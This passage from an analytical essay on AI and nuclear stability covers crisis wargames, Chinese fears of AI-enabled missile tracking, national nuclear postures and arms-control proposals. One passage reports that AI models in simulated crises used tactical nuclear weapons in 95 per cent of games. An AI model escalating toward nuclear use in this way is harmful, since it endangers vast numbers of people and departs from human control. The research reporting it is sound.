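Neither study tests what people do when AI reveals where nuclear weapons are, and no game or survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls on governments and funders to support more experimental games on AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes a scenario exercise with more than 60 officials and experts, but it was a workshop rather than an experiment.

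The lack of such a game matters because the vulnerable teams' caution may not carry over. A government that thinks hackers have blocked its launch orders may see no point in trying to fire. But if it learns that the enemy has found its submarines, it can still fire their missiles and may lose them by waiting. This is a much stronger reason to launch early than the weakness in Schneider and colleagues' game gave players.

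Existing exercises give mixed hints about how far leaders would trust AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *ISTs Efforts in an Age of AI* (2024) describes an earlier tabletop exercise in which players discounted information from AI and trusted human sources more. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a US–China game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in late 2025. Every group insisted that a person approve each shot by an AI system defending Chinese ships, however bad the crisis became. Some of Schneider and colleagues' teams, however, were willing to automate nuclear retaliation, perhaps because they feared that human orders would not get through.

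Automation might also give a vulnerable state some leverage. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO with nuclear weapons. In one version, a computer would launch the weapons automatically if NATO intervened. This made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat, and the politicians nine points more willing to back down. The evidence from the politicians is weaker because their sample was small and they did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable.

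*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a longer paper on the same subject, warns that an enemy could hack an automated system to prevent retaliation. Automating nuclear forces out of fear of hackers might therefore give hackers another target.

### How far to trust a game

Invented countries let officials play without revealing secrets, and make players less likely to repeat their opinions about China or Russia. But Our State and Other State were equals, so we can learn little from the game about the unequal pairs that worried Gartzke and Lindsay most. When Schneider and colleagues surveyed players about how a stronger or weaker enemy would have changed their plans, at least 40 per cent in each case said they would have used cyber operations more, but they did not play out those scenarios.

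Games with real countries suggest that losing a conventional war may be a stronger motive for nuclear use than a vulnerable arsenal. In a CSIS study of a war over Taiwan, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), Chinese teams facing defeat were responsible for seven of the eight cases of nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* reports on 15 runs of a US–China game, probably from the same study. In those runs, America's larger arsenal did not affect how the Chinese teams thought about deterrence, and American first strikes to limit damage brought no benefit. In other Taiwan games, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report*, the Chinese side thought 700 warheads were enough for a secure second strike but still threatened nuclear use early, so confidence in a second strike does not necessarily make a state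 cautious.

Players also know that nobody will die. This could make them reckless or make restraint easier, since they don't have to live with losing territory or being wrong about an attack. *Wargames as Data* (2023) finds Schneider and colleagues' design strong for analysis but notes that playing without an opponent weakens the consequences of players' choices. The design let the researchers compare every team in the same situation. Many players still planned several moves ahead or saved the cyber weapon for later, as they might in a real crisis.

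The players did pay attention. In an online session, 97.5 per cent of them answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who took the same exercise as an ordinary survey.

Group discussion restrained some players. One suggested using the cyber weapon to disable Other State's second strike and then launching a nuclear attack, but the rest of the team refused. Another reported being "overruled and impeached" for wanting a nuclear attack. Real cabinets can restrain leaders too, but an American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. The game may therefore understate the danger from a single determined leader.

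Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon far more powerful than a real one would probably be. They acknowledge that it could work only against a very centralised command system with few backups. Schneider argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that networks with many small hubs and alternative routes make an attacker less sure of success. The game tested only a blocked connection, but Schneider considers false data more dangerous because operators who stop trusting their warning systems may launch by mistake.

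Players who are told about a weakness also don't have to find it or decide whether to believe the intelligence. A real government might argue about the intelligence for months, or never discover the weakness. But a short briefing may be quite realistic for the side with the cyber weapon, as Green and Long's account of classified American war games suggests.

The games are most useful for comparing conditions, such as teams with and without the cyber weapon. They can't give the probability of nuclear war, as CSIS warns about its Taiwan games, because the probability depends heavily on the scenario and the players. AI models can't stand in for people either. In simulated crises between models in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95 per cent of games, according to *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026).

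## How nuclear-armed states have responded

A government that fears for its nuclear forces has years to respond, whereas players in a crisis game have a few hours. It can dig silos, launch warning satellites, change who may order a launch, or propose an agreement. These choices are evidence of how safe it thinks its forces are, but governments also build weapons for other reasons. For example, President Macron's plan for a larger French arsenal is meant to strengthen the security of other European states, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), so the plan is not evidence that France thinks its submarines can be found.

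### What Chinese researchers write about AI

Chris Buckley, a correspondent for The New York Times, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies, and the newspaper published the results in November 2026. He found military researchers worried that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

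Saving that much time could greatly reduce the area in which a mobile launcher might be. Suppose American satellites see a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour, leaders take 30 minutes to decide, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes another 14 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 2,700 square kilometres. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the area is about 335 square kilometres, an eighth as large.

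But a leader planning a surprise attack would decide before the last sightings came in. The important factor would then be how quickly crews could give their missiles new targets, which is a different problem. The 90 seconds would be more useful in a war that had already begun.

Other surveys of Chinese sources describe similar fears. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) reports the view that American AI surveillance could find China's launchers on land and at sea and expose them to long-range conventional and nuclear strikes. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports that analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology thought AI could help hackers paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that a government might feel pressure to use its weapons before it knew who was responsible. Another Chinese article recommended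 more backup links, and networks whose layout is harder for an enemy to map.

These surveys are not fully independent. For the claim about launchers, Yuan cites a 2025 article by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao in a journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, and China Brief apparently relies on it too. For a related claim, that American military AI makes nuclear use more likely, Yuan's footnote reads only "Chinese sources here".

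Some Chinese writers doubt the threat. China Brief cites a 2020 article arguing that drones with conventional bombs could not destroy hardened silos, and that oceans and mountain caves would still protect submarines and mobile launchers. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report that called the problem "not completely unsolvable", since a state could harden its silos. The report added that better reconnaissance might even help, by giving rivals more reliable information about each other. Stanciuc does not report how many of the studies in the newspaper's review were sceptical, so it is hard to tell how common the fear is.

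Military researchers also have reasons to emphasise threats. In 2019, authors linked to the Rocket Force, the service that operates China's land-based missiles, called for faster development of silo-based missiles, which would bring the service money and influence. They may well have been sincere, and policy matched their advice when work on the first new silo field began the next year.

Chinese authors also read American and British research closely, so a fear that appears in a Chinese journal may have started in a Western one. Yuan's footnote on Chinese worries about AI in a crisis cites two works, one of them by the American political scientist Michael Horowitz. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, cites the simulated crises from King's College London in which AI models often used nuclear weapons. These writings show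 that Chinese experts take the problem seriously, but they are weaker evidence that China's leaders have found a particular weakness in their own forces.

### What China has built

Silos and satellites are better evidence than articles of what leaders believe, because they cost far more. China's stockpile has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. To reach 1,000, China would have to add 80 or 90 warheads a year, nearly twice its average since 2019. But the Pentagon reported in 2025 that production had slowed, and Kristensen and colleagues note that the Pentagon no longer repeats an earlier projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

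AI was probably not the original reason for China's nuclear build-up. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, thinks that China's leaders chose the size of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. Most of the AI systems that now worry Chinese researchers did not exist when work on the silos began. Zhang argues that the main causes were American missile defences and American weapons accurate enough to destroy China's missiles in a first strike. AI could make both more effective, so it is a more plausible reason for China to continue the build-up than to have started it.

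China's leaders evidently did not want to rely on concealment alone. Their missile silos are visible from space and depend on numbers and quick launches instead. The leaders would have had less reason to build the silos if they had been sure that their mobile launchers and submarines would stay hidden.

China is also working on its submarines. On 6 July 2026 one of them fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues think this was the first full-range test of a JL-2. The JL-2 cannot reach the continental United States from Chinese waters, and the Pentagon thinks China's submarines now carry the longer-range JL-3 instead. Although the test is good evidence that a Chinese crew can launch a missile, it doesn't show whether the submarine could evade American forces hunting it in a war.

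The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards launch on warning, which the Chinese military calls an "early warning counterstrike". China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and its missile crews train for rapid launches. In an exercise in November 2021, organisers told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. It is unclear whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional.

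Kristensen and colleagues are not convinced that China has adopted launch on warning as a policy. Warning satellites and quick-firing missiles could also help China scatter its forces in a crisis, or retaliate soon after an attack. Because China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, it has few missiles it could use in a nuclear reply within half an hour. To launch on warning, Xi would have to give live warheads in peacetime to the Rocket Force, whose two top officials he removed in 2023 after a corruption investigation. Chinese officials have also said that launch on warning would violate China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

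The Chinese government has published little about its reasons for building up its nuclear forces. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control, which Saalman quotes, mentions work on early warning, command, rapid response, survivability and "missile penetration", or getting past defences. One would expect a government worried about a first strike followed by missile defence to make these improvements. But the Arms Control Association points out that the paper neither acknowledges the build-up nor explains the thinking behind it.

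### Vulnerability, status or coercion

Experts disagree about whether China is responding to new military threats or wants to change the international order, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted.

The vulnerability explanation rests partly on China's past. Zhang argues that China has always built its force against its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and once Chinese leaders thought they could strike back at Soviet cities, they stopped adding weapons and producing plutonium and enriched uranium for them. China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but the United States was then nearly an ally, and Chinese leaders came to see it as their main adversary only after 2011. A government that mainly wanted prestige would probably not have stopped in the 1980s, though China was also much poorer then and had other uses for the money.

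Vulnerability explains only part of what China is building. It is adding more submarines of a class so noisy that some Chinese scholars have suggested using it only for training. It is also building 30 new silos for liquid-fuelled missiles, which are probably less likely to survive an attack than its newer missiles. China's leaders might build these anyway if they wanted every type of weapon that the United States and Russia have. But a government seeking prestige would normally boast about 320 new silos, and China has barely acknowledged them.

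Some American officials think China wants to coerce its neighbours or prepare for a limited nuclear war. The best evidence is China's accurate regional missile, the DF-26, and the Pentagon's view that China is "probably pursuing" warheads with yields below ten kilotons. Such weapons would be more useful for a limited strike on a military base than for retaliation against an American city. But China might also want them as a reply to low-yield American weapons. Ellis (2025) is much more alarmed by the build-up than Zhang, but accepts in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* that China's older silo missiles are too inaccurate for counterforce, even with several warheads each.

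Another form of coercion is harder to rule out. If China were sure it could retaliate, it might feel freer to start a conventional war over Taiwan, because an American nuclear threat would be less credible. A force built for this purpose would look almost the same as one built out of fear, since both need a secure second strike. Chinese sources contain little direct discussion of such a plan, but a government that had one would probably keep it secret.

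How China's build-up proceeds would help to tell these motives apart. If China is mainly worried about vulnerability, the build-up should slow once enough weapons would survive a first strike, and speed up if the United States expands its missile defences. If it mainly wants status, it would keep building until it had about as many warheads as the United States, whatever the United States built. If it wants to coerce its neighbours, it would probably put low-yield weapons in regional units and practise using them alongside conventional forces.

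Whether China fills its silos would be another clue to its motives. If it leaves many empty, they are probably meant to draw American warheads, which makes sense only as protection. Filling them all would be harder to interpret, because either fear or ambition could lead a government to do it.

The recent slowdown is consistent with China approaching the number of warheads it needs, but a shortage of plutonium or Xi's distrust of the Rocket Force could also explain it. On present evidence, vulnerability explains the silos and warning satellites better than it explains the low-yield weapons.

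### Russia's overlapping protections

Russia uses nearly every remedy. It has missiles in silos, on lorries and in submarines, and it can launch on warning. In March 2018 President Putin presented new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and described them as an answer to American missile defences. They do little about the separate danger that an enemy could find the launchers before they fire. They also carry risks. In August 2019 an explosion killed at least five Russian specialists who, according to the United States, were recovering one of the cruise missiles from the sea.

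The best-known Russian remedy is Perimeter, a system that the Soviet Union put into service in 1985 in case a first strike killed its leaders. According to former Soviet officers, it is only partly automatic, because leaders have to switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detect nuclear explosions and it loses contact with the General Staff, a few officers in a deep bunker can send launch orders to the surviving forces, using rockets that broadcast the orders as they fly.

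Perimeter gives great power to a few officers who may know very little about what has happened. But it can also make a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who is confident that Russia will retaliate even if its government is killed has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Russia had such a warning in January 1995, when its radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Aides brought President Yeltsin the case used to authorise a launch.

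Russian doctrine also allows nuclear use if an enemy interferes with critical sites in a way that would disrupt nuclear retaliation. The wording seems broad enough to cover a cyber attack. However, Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukrainian drones damaged one of its early-warning radars in May 2024 and bombers at several bases a year later. Those attacks left most of its nuclear force untouched, so Russian leaders may not have thought the attacks met the condition. Even so, Russia's response suggests that a published threat is a poor guide to what a government will do, especially when that government still has hundreds of missiles.

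### North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

North Korea has far fewer weapons and a single leader whose death might paralyse the state. South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leadership if the North uses nuclear weapons. In September 2022 North Korea passed a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces, but if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately", under a plan made in advance.

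The law does not describe how this would work. "Automatically" might mean that a machine would launch the weapons, but it could equally mean that officers have orders to fire if they hear of an attack on Kim. There may also be no such arrangement. If its enemies believed the law, North Korea would gain from it either way, because killing Kim would no longer look like a way to stop a nuclear attack.

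The threat protects North Korea's command more than its missiles. An attacker that expected to miss a few launchers, and hoped their crews would not fire without Kim, would have to reconsider attacking. The threat would not deter an attacker that could destroy every launcher, because the officers with permission to fire would have no launchers left.

If the arrangement is real, its greatest weakness is the signal that triggers it. The 2010 failure in Wyoming showed that one badly seated circuit card can disrupt communications. A North Korean officer who lost contact with Pyongyang during a crisis would have to decide whether the cause was a broken cable, a cyber attack or a bomb. He might have little reliable information and good reason to fear punishment for waiting. An American or South Korean attack on communications could therefore start a nuclear war even if it was meant only to help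 win a conventional war.

Other authoritarian leaders may be less willing to share control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that they dislike delegating important decisions, and cites China, where one chairman holds military authority. A leader who fears a coup may see a trusted general with launch authority as a greater danger than a foreign first strike.

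### Pakistan and India

Missiles can fly between Pakistan and India in a few minutes, so neither can rely much on launch on warning. Pakistan depends more on hiding and moving its weapons. In 2011 The Atlantic reported that Pakistan had begun moving some of them in ordinary vans with little visible security, to hide them from India and the United States. Pakistan's government denied the report.

If the report was right, the method makes weapons harder for a neighbour to find but easier for armed groups at home to steal. Suppose Pakistan moves each of 50 weapons once a month, and thieves succeed on one journey in 10,000. The chance of losing at least one weapon over a year is then about 6 per cent. Armed convoys would reduce that chance, but satellites and spies could spot them more easily.

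Pakistan also has a nuclear missile called Nasr, with a range of about 60 to 70 kilometres, for use against invading Indian troops. Indian forces might overrun or destroy these missiles early in a war, so Pakistani commanders would want permission to fire before that happened. Pakistan says it keeps central control of the missiles. Doing so under attack might mean losing them, but delegating control could allow a local officer to start a nuclear war.

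India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and is putting some of them on submarines, which should make its second-strike force much harder to destroy. But a submarine on patrol has to carry complete weapons, so India must give up some of the safety of keeping warheads apart from missiles. Saalman found that Indian officials rarely discuss AI and nuclear forces together, so there is little evidence of whether they share China's fears. Accidents are a more visible worry. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan during maintenance. The missile was apparently unarmed, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

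### Which remedies are worth the risk

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it adds to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| More weapons | An attacker with too few warheads | Rivals may build more; more weapons to guard |
| Moving weapons | An attacker that cannot track them continuously | Road accidents and theft; leaving base can look like preparation for war |
| Decoys and empty silos | An attacker that cannot tell real weapons from false ones | Rivals may assume that every silo is full |
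| Earlier launch | The destruction of silos and bases | Nuclear war because of a false alarm |
| Delegated or automatic launch | The death of leaders or loss of communications | A launch by mistake or without permission |

Decoys and empty silos add the least danger of accident, because nobody can launch them. Their drawback is political, since American planners have to consider the possibility that all of China's silos are full, and may respond by asking for more warheads.

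Earlier launch is hardest to justify for a country that already has other forces that would survive an attack. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years, and a leader would launch in response to one in 100 such alarms. Over 50 years, the chance of an accidental nuclear war would be about 5 per cent. In return, the country could launch its silo missiles before they were destroyed, but it may not need them if its submarines are safe. A country with only silo missiles would gain much more from launching early, at the same risk of an accident.

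Better AI surveillance could push states towards riskier remedies, such as launch on warning. Tunnels and decoys work less well if the enemy can tell where the real missiles are, but launch on warning works even if the enemy knows the location of every missile. This may be why it is more dangerous for a state to fear that its missiles can be found than to fear that the enemy has more of them.

Jiang reports that some Chinese experts instead recommend keeping China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, because its command system can then be simpler and its leaders are under less pressure to decide quickly. This is sensible as long as the leaders are confident that enough weapons would survive an attack, which many Chinese researchers now doubt.

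### Keeping hackers out of nuclear command

The most direct proposal is for states to agree not to break into each other's NC3. Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, suggests that China and the United States consider promising not to attack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command, including by corrupting their data. Jiang adds that a command network may share equipment with civilian systems, so the two countries would first have to work out which parts to leave alone.

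In September 2026 Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who both take part in an unofficial US–China dialogue, published narrower recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command or most important infrastructure. Jiang wants a ban on AI attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and an agreed definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments mean the same thing by it.

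These rules could prevent an attack that no government had ordered. They would do much less to protect a second strike, because a human officer could still order the intrusion. Neither government has publicly endorsed them. Beijing has even become vaguer about human control. In 2024 it agreed with Washington that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Saalman notes that its 2025 white paper refers only to human control of "relevant weapon systems".

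A full ban on intrusions would be very hard to verify. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that a foreign intruder is in its launch network, and its inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of finding an intruder if one is there. If they find nothing, the government's estimate should fall only from 50 to 47 per cent. The other country may have kept its promise, but it has no way to show this. It could not open all its spy agencies to inspection, and even if it did, an inspector might miss one program on one computer.

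The United States and China made a similar promise in 2015, when they agreed not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on what a hacker intended and neither side trusted the other to judge that. The same problem would arise in a nuclear network, where the access needed for spying can also be used for sabotage. Trust has not improved since. In October 2025 China accused the NSA of a long campaign against its national time service, and the United States has accused Chinese hackers of several large intrusions.

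The stronger side also has less to gain from a ban. If American agencies can get into a rival's command system and think the rival cannot get into theirs, the United States would give up an advantage by promising to stay out and get very little in return. A promise would be worth more to the United States if it believed that its own system was vulnerable too, or that the rival might fire early out of fear.

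### Fail-safe reviews and hotlines

In a fail-safe review, a country looks for ways its own nuclear forces could be used by mistake, without permission, or because of false information. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Jiang recommends that China and the United States each hold reviews and share what they safely can.

A review is useful even if no other country does one, because it can find faults that the owner can fix. It could also make a ban on intrusions a little easier to trust. In the earlier example, if inspectors who would find nine intruders out of ten searched and found none, the chance of a hidden one would fall from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. But a country can't publish the results without showing an enemy where to look. The review may therefore reassure its own leaders, but a rival has to take their word for it.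 A review of the command system also doesn't make submarines or mobile launchers any harder to find.

Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that a strange cyber operation was accidental or still under investigation. The United States announced a similar channel in its account of Trump and Xi's September 2026 meeting. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, stresses that the plan has no means of enforcement or verification and treats it as a way to reduce misunderstanding rather than as arms control.

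China may not answer a call in time. In February 2023, its officials refused to take American calls about the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak until the top leaders have agreed on a response. That may take days, far longer than a missile's flight. Another problem is that a government that had ordered an attack would have good reason to call it an accident.

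### Proposals to limit tracking and prompt launch

During the Cold War, Soviet and Western writers proposed setting aside areas of sea where SSBNs could patrol without enemy attack submarines hunting them. A modern version might keep American attack submarines out of Russia's bastions and China's home waters. If it worked, it would reduce the fear that a country would lose its second strike in a crisis at sea.

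Such zones would be hard to enforce because attack submarines are designed to avoid detection. The defender's seabed sensors might detect a violation, but the defender would hesitate to complain if doing so revealed how well the sensors worked. If they detected nothing, it could not be sure that no submarine had entered. The United States would also object that China's conventional attack submarines could shelter in the same waters during a war over Taiwan.

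China complains about being tracked, but it might not want such limits to apply to its own forces either. China Brief reports that some Chinese analysts hope to use large numbers of cheap underwater drones to find American SSBNs in narrow passages and follow them.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends that states move away from plans for prompt retaliation and discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. The first change would give leaders more time and reduce the danger of false alarms. But a government will give up early launch only if it trusts its other protections, so the most frightened states are the least likely to agree. Firebreaks are software, and a state could remove its own without anyone noticing.

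Jiang would also ban nuclear weapons from unmanned vehicles, starting in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Russia has a strong reason to refuse a global ban, because Poseidon is an unmanned vehicle. Jiang admits that the proposals as a whole fall "far short" of verifiable assurances, but thinks doing nothing would be worse.

Other countries could count missile interceptors in orbit or on the ground far more easily than they could find a hidden program or a quiet submarine, so limits on missile defences would be easier to check. The American–Soviet treaty of 1972 limited such defences for 30 years. Zhang expects the size of China's build-up to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States chooses to build. Limits on missile defences would not stop AI from finding launchers, but they would leave an attacker with less protection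 against the ones it missed. The political obstacles are large. The United States is expanding its missile defences, and Perry World House doubts that agreements designed for two superpowers can be made to work for three.
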